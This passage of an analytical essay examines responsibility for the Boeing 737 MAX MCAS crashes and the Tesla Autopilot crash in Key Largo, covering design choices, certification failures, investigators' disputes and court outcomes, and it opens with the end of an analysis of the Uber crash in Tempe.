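Ryan and colleagues analyse the case with a model built on statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The model separates four meanings of "responsible": having a task, being a cause, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They draw a diagram of who was supposed to do what before the crash. Then they mark each task with a word for how it went wrong, such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient", and change the links to show what followed. For example, they mark the software's task of warning about a collision as "late". The software is a cause of the harm, but it can't be legally liable or morally responsible, so the diagram leads back to the people and organisations whose tasks affected it.

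In one chain in the diagram, Uber's insufficient risk analysis leads to poor software performance, then to the late warning, and finally to the operator's late intervention. The operator is still at fault, but the diagram shows how other people's failures added to what she had to deal with. The accompanying table attributes several causes of the crash to Uber: limited monitoring of operators, poor risk analysis, the deactivated brakes and the lack of a safety culture. Each entry in the liability column reads "not tested".

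They hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture but treat the inadequate risk analysis as merely a cause, since it may have resulted from pressure to deliver and was perhaps not voluntary. Such pressure might excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is harder to see how it could excuse the company, whose managers were applying it. The confusion arises because the public documents rarely name individuals, so the model has to represent the engineer, the manager and the chief executive as a single actor called Uber. Without names, or at least job titles, nobody can tell whether the person who approved the one-second pause knew that the second operator was about to be removed.

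## The Boeing 737 MAX and the software that pushed the nose down, 2018 to 2019

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each, a false sensor reading activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

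MCAS was far simpler than the software in the Uber car. It issued a command when a few fixed conditions were met, without classifying objects or making predictions. It still counts as an autonomous system because it acted on sensor readings without pilot input. Its simplicity makes fault easier to trace, because nobody can blame the crashes on the unpredictability of a neural network. Investigators in three countries also examined the decisions behind it, and together they covered all four questions.

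### What MCAS did

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo, and gave it larger engines than earlier 737s had, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engine casings produced extra lift and the nose rose too easily. Certification rules require that the pilot has to pull harder on the controls as the aircraft nears a stall, the point at which the wing loses its lift. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling within those rules. It pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pilots also adjust (or "trim") to balance the aircraft.

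In the version that went into service, the sequence was as follows:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack. MCAS read only one of them.
2. If the reading passed a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It moved at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped and reset.
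4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

A full movement of the stabilizer, 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, took about 9.3 seconds. Normally the measured angle of attack would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would stop. But a sensor stuck at a high reading would not register the change, so the cycle could keep repeating.

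On older 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic trim. Boeing disabled that interruption for MCAS, which was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches. This disconnected the stabiliser's motor, so they then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

### Three flights with a false reading

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted the aircraft with a refurbished left vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the next flight, to Jakarta. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recounts how an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The crew landed safely.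 The captain wrote several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser's movements or the use of the cutout switches.

The next morning's crew therefore took off with the same vane and without the most useful information about it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming it back up while the first officer looked for a checklist, and this kept the aircraft flying for several minutes. Then the captain handed the controls to the first officer, who pressed the trim switches too briefly to undo what MCAS had done, and the aircraft dived.

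In Ethiopia, the left vane failed shortly after take-off and soon read 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15. MCAS triggered four times. After the second, the crew used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, so the third had no effect. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the engines were near take-off power. As the speed rose, the force of the air made the hand wheel too heavy to turn. The crew appear to have reconnected the motor so that they could trim electrically, and the fourth activation put the aircraft into its final dive.

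### One vane and a four-second pilot

The domain model in MCAS rested on a single assumption, that a high reading from one vane meant the aircraft was close to a stall. The other vane was working on all three flights, so comparing the two readings would have exposed the fault. On the Ethiopian aircraft, even a crude plausibility check would have helped, because the faulty vane gave an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, which is impossible for an airliner climbing away from a runway.

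Boeing accepted a single sensor because it also assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS movement. US certification rules grade a failure by its consequences. Designers must ensure that no single fault can cause a failure that could destroy the aircraft, but the rules are looser for a failure that only adds to the crew's workload and reduces the margin of safety. Boeing put an unwanted MCAS movement in ordinary flight in the milder class because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and trim against it, as they would for any other runaway stabiliser. Federal guidance assumed that they would do so within four seconds.

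The stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. In ten, it moves the full 2.5 degrees, about half its nose-down travel. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal requirements documents between 2015 and 2018. The rules did not require Boeing to share it with the FAA (the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft), airlines or pilots, and the House committee found no sign that it had.

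The documents described the slow response as exceptional and about four seconds as typical, so they don't show that Boeing expected crews to fail. But Boeing did know that six seconds of confusion, in a test pilot who knew MCAS existed, could turn a nuisance into a crash. A designer who knew this would want either a second sensor or strong evidence that slow responses were very rare, and Boeing had neither.

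Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, was more lenient about the assumption itself. Its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) found that Boeing's expectations of pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Having followed the guidelines is a weaker excuse for Boeing than for a company with no better information, because Boeing had the 2012 result on file.

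### What the pilots could know

Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the Lion Air crash. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued, and still maintained after the crash, that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills a pilot needed.

Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the differences from the older 737 small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. As early as June 2013, staff had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed-trim system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". This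 explains why so few people at Boeing supported a fuller description of MCAS, though it doesn't prove that anyone knowingly risked lives to avoid paying the discount.

The AOA Disagree alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two vanes gave different readings. It was standard on the MAX, but the software made it depend on an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem. It found the problem in August 2017, decided to postpone the repair until 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers. A year later, it sent Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

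Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety. In the air, it would have added one more message to a crowded panel, with no reference to the stabiliser. It would probably have been more useful on the ground. KNKT concluded that because the alert never appeared, the crew on the evening before the crash could not report it, and the engineers in Jakarta had nothing to direct them to the faulty vane.

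The bad reading also set off many unhelpful warnings. The stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran almost continuously. The computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude readings, so the pilots also saw messages that those readings disagreed, each with its own checklist. They had to work out that the moving stabiliser was the urgent problem while the warnings drew their attention elsewhere. Other modern Boeing airliners have a central display that ranks faults to help crews decide what to deal with first. The FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the MAX because of the expense.

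Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was complacent, these crews were fully occupied with the emergency. The interface did too little to help them find its cause. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots in November 2018, a Boeing official said that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system", but Boeing had not described the function to pilots.

### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the air has less force at low speed and the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. It also removed the g-force condition, because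 an aircraft can approach a stall slowly without any unusual g-force. After that change, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane to detect a stall.

The programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House investigators could not establish whether the two actions were coordinated. They may not have been, since large companies often fail to pass news between offices, but the FAA was left believing that the system it was certifying was weaker than it was.

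Boeing updated its internal requirements document on the same day, repeating the warning about a ten-second response. But Boeing did not redo the analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed, as it acknowledged to the FAA in a December 2018 briefing. It also acknowledged that it had never examined what would happen if one vane was lost and the other then gave false readings, because it considered this dangerous combination extremely improbable.

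In safety recommendations of September 2019, the NTSB identified a further weakness in the simulator tests. To see how pilots would cope, Boeing had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. It therefore judged how pilots would handle the whole failure from tests that left out the stick shaker and the several messages that the crews in Indonesia and Ethiopia also faced. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses.

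Engineers at the company raised the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot's trim, engineers discussed the effect of faulty readings again, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as happened on Lion Air 610.

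Nobody acted on these warnings, partly because the engineer with the authority to approve the redesign knew little about it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he signed he did not know that MCAS relied on one vane, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. His testimony makes the approval process look more reckless, while making him look less so. It also connects a named person to a decision and to what he knew, and the public record on Tempe lacks evidence of this kind.

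### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it allows some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives. They were meant to act for the FAA when they judged a design, but Boeing paid their salaries.

Some of the representatives knew about the problems. One had asked the question about a single vane in 2015, and one raised the concern about faulty readings in 2016. At least four knew of the ten-second test, and another agreed to delay repairing the AOA Disagree alert. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

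An international panel of regulators reached compatible conclusions in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to Reuters, the panel found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted. The panel also criticised the FAA for assigning too few specialists to the new design and said FAA staff knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). It thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special review if they had known the full details, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way not foreseen when the regulations were written.

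Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff largely accepted this and took it as proof that the rules were inadequate. They noted that authorised representatives had not always broken a regulation by staying silent. Role responsibility is therefore hard to assign, because the rules did not clearly oblige the representatives to share what they knew, and the FAA, which had a duty to ask, did not know what to ask about. Complying with the rules would not by itself clear Boeing of negligence.

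### Fifteen more crashes

The danger was foreseeable after the Lion Air crash. On 6 and 7 November 2018, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for pilots whose aircraft trimmed itself nose-down because of a false reading. Neither document named MCAS. FAA staff had put the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked.

In December, the FAA ran a standard risk assessment, and estimated that without a repair to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. In outline, the method multiplies the expected number of faults by the chance that a fault ends in a crash, and then by the number of people on board. The figures imply about 193 deaths per crash, or a nearly full aircraft each time. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said at a hearing in December 2019 that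 the FAA had assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If one crew in 100 fails and the result is 15 crashes, the assessment must have allowed for about

15 / 0.01 = 1,500

false readings over the fleet's lifetime.

Spread over decades, 15 crashes can look like a small risk for the next few months. The estimate was for a fleet that would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, and only about 300 were flying that winter. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the chance of another crash in the 132 days between the two accidents was roughly

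300 × (15 / 4,800) × (132 / 365) / 30 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 per cent. This probably helps to explain why officials thought the MAX could keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which a Boeing official expected to take about six weeks.

The result depends almost entirely on the FAA's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope, which was optimistic, as Boeing's earlier assumption about pilots had been. By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. If half of crews failed, the expected number of crashes would be 50 times higher, at about 0.56, and the chance of at least one would be over 40 per cent. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the November instructions should have made crews more likely to cope. But even a failure rate of one in ten would have raised the chance of another crash that winter to about 11 per cent.

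The FAA had options short of grounding the fleet. It could have required simulator sessions with a false sensor reading and all the alarms it triggered, or told every pilot plainly what MCAS was and how it restarted. In January 2019, Boeing instead asked the FAA to require only printed material about MCAS, the lightest level of training.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. When they asked whether the single sensor, the unexamined redesign and the inoperative alert had raised red flags for him after the first crash, he said they had not, because the design was "based on pilot intervention and action". The FAA said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify a grounding. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and after China, the European Union and Canada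 had acted.

### Where the investigators disagree

Official bodies do not dispute that MCAS acted on false readings in both crashes, but they disagree about the pilots' role and where the false readings came from.

| Investigators | The pilots | The false reading |
|---|---|---|
| KNKT, on Lion Air 610 | Weak handling, use of checklists and communication contributed; the same weaknesses had appeared in training | A repair shop had miscalibrated the vane, and the test after its installation may not have been done properly |
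| Ethiopia's bureau, on Ethiopian 302 | Not part of the probable cause | Electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture |
| NTSB, on Ethiopian 302 | Poor use of electric trim and engine power was a cause; the airline's preparation of its crews contributed | A bird or other object struck the vane |
| House committee staff, on both | Mostly experienced, and critics had blamed them unfairly | Noted allegations of bad maintenance at both airlines, but gave them little weight |

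KNKT attributes the crash to the widest range of causes. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, KNKT found that Boeing set the events in motion but that the disaster also required other factors, nine in all. The mechanic in Denpasar had supplied photographs as proof of his work on the vane, but investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA closed the Florida repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, in October 2019. Several of these failings pass the counterfactual test, since a correctly calibrated vane or a complete log entry would probably have saved flight 610. Neither would have protected another aircraft whose vane failed for a different reason, as happened five months later.

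The dispute over the Ethiopian crash was more bitter. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives one probable cause, repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS because of a false reading (reproduced in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*). The bureau left out the NTSB's comments, and the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The NTSB accepted that MCAS had started the emergency but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French investigators who had helped with the flight recorders also objected, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

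Both sides had an interest in the findings, since the Ethiopian bureau is part of the transport ministry of a government that owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the country that built and certified the aircraft. But the NTSB's technical argument is hard to dismiss. The November instructions mentioned that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the column before using the cutout switches. If the crew had fully relieved those forces and reduced engine power, they could probably have turned the manual trim wheel. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, complained in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the investigators should have explored much more fully why the crew did not take effective action.

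The Ethiopian Airlines pilots' errors belong among the causes of the crash, but they are a poor reason to find the pilots at fault. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s but reportedly had not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The first officer had 207 hours on 737s. They had less than six minutes, and they did remember the cutout switches, which the Lion Air crew on the fatal flight never used. Their mistakes were in the order and timing of their actions, which nobody had let them practise with the alarms sounding. The airline is partly responsible for that lack of practice, as the NTSB argued. The rest of the responsibility belongs to Boeing, which had discouraged simulator training, and to the FAA, which had not insisted on it.

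The House staff were right to object to the suggestion that better-trained American pilots would have coped, but they had no comparison to support or refute it. Flight hours are also a poor guide to how a pilot handles a rare failure. KNKT had the Lion Air crew's training records, which showed weaknesses. A design that relies on pilots has to work for the less able ones too, because airlines employ them and regulators license them.

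Boeing's repair suggests that the burden of precaution had been modest. According to Boeing's response to the Indonesian report, the redesigned MCAS operates only if both vanes agree, activates once for each event, and can never overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. The aircraft already had the second vane. The FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX. It also required pilots to complete simulator training before flying the aircraft again. The grounding lasted 20 months, partly because the review found other problems.

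### Who answered for it

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS; the charge did not concern the system's design. Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. In exchange, prosecutors deferred the prosecution and agreed to drop the case if Boeing complied with the agreement. According to the agreement, the misconduct was confined to a few people and senior management did not assist it.

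Prosecutors then tried one of the two, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Forkner had fought simulator training and boasted to a colleague in 2017 about the money he had saved the company. But he did not choose the single vane or decide against a new failure analysis, and prosecutors charged none of the people who did. Boeing had admitted to a fraud committed through its employees, but no court has convicted any of them.

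The rest of the criminal case ended without a trial, as the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025, the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and made further reforms. According to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*, the deal included another $444.5 million for the victims' families and let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. The earlier plea deal would have required an independent monitor.

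O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. FlightGlobal quotes him as saying that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he held that he had no power to refuse on that ground. Families of the victims appealed. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had consulted them adequately and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case in May. In passing, the court attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS, a summary that leaves out the vane, the redesign and the missing analysis.

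Boeing settled nearly all the civil suits confidentially. Three over the Ethiopian crash had gone to a jury by August 2026, and La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) lists the awards: $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24, and $29 million in August to the family of Mick Ryan, an Irish engineer with the UN's World Food Programme. Two more cases were still pending, according to Sky TG24's *Boeing, 29 mln alla famiglia di una vittima della tragedia* (2026). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that at the August trial Ryan's widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility in open court for the first time. Because of that admission, the family did not have to prove that Boeing was liable, and the jury had only to set damages. It did not have to decide which of Boeing's choices had been negligent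 or who had made them.

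## The Tesla Autopilot crash in Key Largo and the jury that divided the fault, 2019 to 2026

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide fault between Tesla and a plainly careless driver, a task that Boeing's admission of responsibility had spared the jury in the Ryan case. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in Benavides v. Tesla.

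Autopilot had two main parts. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and slowed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and Autosteer kept the car between the lane markings. The driver had to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. SAE, an engineering society that grades driving automation from 0 to 5, calls this Level 2.

### The last minute of the drive

Most of the facts were undisputed. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set them out in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what claims and expert evidence the jury would hear. Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road with no central divider and few lights. People walk along it and stop their cars beside it. McGee knew it well from a 100-mile commute he drove two or three times a week.

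On such roads, Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. He pressed it lightly enough that Autopilot stayed on and kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a warning that the cruise control would no longer brake. He received no other alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a message without giving a reason.

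The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. McGee told the police that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

Would an alarm have helped? Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, found from the car's video that it had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. Measurements in a reconstruction by Tesla's experts put the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign, so the car still had about 103 metres to go. At 62 mph, or 27.7 metres per second, that takes 3.7 seconds. If McGee had needed two seconds to sit up and brake, he would have covered 55 metres first. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², he would then have needed another

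27.7² / (2 × 8) ≈ 48 m,

and would have stopped almost exactly at the Tahoe. Had he taken half a second longer, he would have hit it at about 34 mph. An alarm at that moment would probably have made the crash much less severe, but only a quick response would have prevented it.

### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

Autopilot monitored a driver's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force, it showed a message and then sounded a chime. After three warnings, it locked the driver out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. But the software counted a drive as over once the driver put the car in park. McGee would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot, on average two and a half minutes after the lockout.

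He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car. Autopilot was on for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time and warned him for inattention roughly every ten miles. On his last drive he had one strikeout, and one more chime would have given him a second.

This record matters because Florida's product law covers foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer must allow for the ways people can reasonably be expected to use its product, including some careless ones, but it need not make the product foolproof. Tesla's software had counted McGee's lapses for three months, but it had no rule for a driver who kept repeating them, so McGee could cancel the twenty-third lockout as easily as the first.

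Tesla had also received a general warning. After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. It called steering-wheel force a "poor surrogate" for attention. Tesla did not respond, and it pointed out in court that NHTSA, the regulator, had later rejected the recommendations. That weakens the case that Tesla defied an accepted standard, but the company still knew about the danger two years before McGee's crash.

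### A road outside the design domain

In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads and told drivers not to use it where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. McGee could still switch it on along Card Sound Road because the software did not enforce this operational design domain. The plaintiffs argued that this made the design defective.

Tesla could have confined Autopilot to the roads it was intended for, as one of the company's own experts conceded. The car's navigation system could identify the class of road, and the software already used that information to restrict the car's speed. Tesla also already made some decisions about safe use for the driver, by blocking Autosteer when a seat belt was unfastened or the headlights were off.

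After the verdict, Tesla (2025) set out its answers in a motion asking Bloom to overturn it. More than 70 models on sale in 2019 offered driver assistance, it said, and only the Cadillac CT-6 restricted it by location (geofencing). Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had to know exactly where that was safe. Under SAE's guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decided when to use the system. Tesla added that Autopilot followed lane markings rather than a map, and that a geofence would have kept a safety feature from drivers on other roads and reduced the data Tesla collected for improvements.

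The comparison with other carmakers is the strongest of these arguments, though common practice is not a complete defence. Cummings named Ford as a second company that restricted its system, but Ford's BlueCruise did not reach customers until 2021, after the crash. The argument about lost safety benefits is weaker, because Tesla's manual told drivers not to use Autosteer on the roads where a geofence would have blocked it.

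### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the floor

McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash. Tesla argued that its monitoring system therefore had nothing to detect and could not have caused the crash. The plaintiffs replied that the system was supposed to check McGee's attention, yet he had satisfied it while groping for a phone. Cummings thought a camera pointed at McGee's face would have detected that he was looking away.

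Tesla said that only four cars in 2019 had such cameras and that sensing hands on the wheel was then the industry's best practice. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, which guards against some of the hindsight that affects all investigations. It also limits what anyone can conclude from NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot, which came about five years after the crash. The regulator found that Tesla's weak checks on drivers were badly matched to how much of the driving Autopilot did.

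Tesla cannot defend the lockout rule by pointing to the state of the art, though, because the software already counted strikeouts and a longer suspension would not have required a camera or new technology. Tesla has since introduced a one-week suspension, and Bloom observed that the company would be "hard-pressed" to say it had done so without considering the safety benefit.

### A car that detected what it hit

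The car detected the Tahoe but did nothing. Tesla explained that the detection came from a "shadow mode", software that gathered data for future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. The working systems, Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking, reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The Tahoe was off the road and side-on. Tesla said that a car that braked for everything outside its lane would often brake unnecessarily, and that frequent false warnings would teach drivers to ignore real ones. It also said no reasonable buyer would expect a car to stop while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

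Uber faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, but Tesla had stronger evidence that nobody had solved it. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, drove 2019 models from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo at about 60 mph towards the side of a parked vehicle at night. According to Tesla, the tests showed that none of the best cars of that year could have avoided the crash. Bloom let the jury hear about the night tests but excluded a set that Harrington had run in daylight at 25 mph, with the target car directly ahead. The cars' driver-assistance systems were off in all the tests, so the comparison was fair only if McGee's foot on the pedal had disabled the equivalent functions in the Tesla, which the two sides disputed.

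The plaintiffs' experts could not say which part of the car had failed. Cummings thought Autopilot might have suppressed the emergency braking, or the braking might have failed independently. She also argued that Tesla had labelled obstacles for its vision software only on and near highways, which left Autopilot effectively blind elsewhere. This seems to conflict with the claim that the car recognised the pedestrian and the Tahoe, but they can both be true if, as Tesla said, the software that recognised obstacles was separate from the software that drove. In that case the working domain model lacked an obstacle beyond the end of the road, even though another program in the same car had found one.

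Florida law let the plaintiffs rely on the consumer-expectations test, so they did not have to propose a better design. Tesla had encouraged high expectations. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car would avoid hitting anything dense in its path, even "an alien spaceship". A Tesla commercial from the same year said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas with their hands off the wheel, and he thought his car would stop for a parked vehicle.

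Testing might have exposed this gap, but NHTSA's standard tests of warning and braking systems in 2019 covered collisions with the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. They did not cover high speeds, darkness or a vehicle seen from the side, so a car could pass them all without being tested for an unlit T-junction. The pre-trial evidence about Tesla's own testing was thin. Autosteer carried a "beta" label, and the plaintiffs' other main expert, the crash investigator Alan Moore, said this exposed McGee to significant risk. Bloom excluded that opinion because Moore had not explained what Tesla meant by the word or how it made the car more dangerous.

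### Warnings that nobody had to read

The manual contained more than a dozen relevant warnings, including one that above 50 mph the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle. McGee had read none of them. In Florida, a buyer who has not read a warning usually cannot claim that it was inadequate, unless the manufacturer made it hard to read. The manual was on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that the warnings in it were difficult to find and that Tesla had no way to ensure drivers saw them.

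Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about the danger of not watching the road because that danger was obvious. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida thought the jury had to ask instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he also called Autopilot a "copilot" and expected it to avoid crashes. The main display showed messages telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom classed these as instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention injury or death.

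Better-worded warnings would probably not have helped McGee much, as he had ignored dozens of chimes. For drivers like him, Smart and colleagues would require a product that is safe without a warning.

### Would he have crashed anyway?

Tesla's most persuasive argument was about causation. Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, as other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. Cummings conceded that saying whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot would be speculation, and that no study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than others. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

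Moore's main counterfactual was a one-week suspension of Autopilot after each strikeout. Tesla objected that this would have changed the timing of all later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available on 25 April. It also criticized the undocumented conversations with Tesla owners that Moore used as research to support the view that drivers behave better under such a rule.

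The objection about timing is weaker than it looks, because McGee had a strikeout earlier on the same drive. If a suspension from a previous trip had still been running, Autopilot would already have been off. If not, and he had driven as he did, that day's strikeout would have switched it off before he reached the junction. Autopilot would have been on only if the threat of losing it had made him attentive enough to avoid a strikeout, and then he might well have been watching the road.

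It is harder to know what he would have done with Autopilot off. Drivers reach for phones in ordinary cars too, but without Autosteer, a driver who looks at the floor soon drifts out of his lane, which gives him a strong reason to look up quickly or leave the phone where it is. Bloom required the plaintiffs to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and the law allows more than one such cause. By that standard, the lockout and geofencing theories are reasonably strong, and the braking theory is the weakest.

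None of this excuses McGee. He was speeding at night on a road he knew, and nothing prevented him from stopping, so he does not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone.

### How 33 per cent became $243 million

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, which determines who pays what. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Jurors have no formula for reaching such figures, so they compare how badly each party behaved and how much its behaviour contributed to the harm.

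The jury also valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the award to Benavides's estate as $19.5 million, which implies a full award to the estate of about $59 million.

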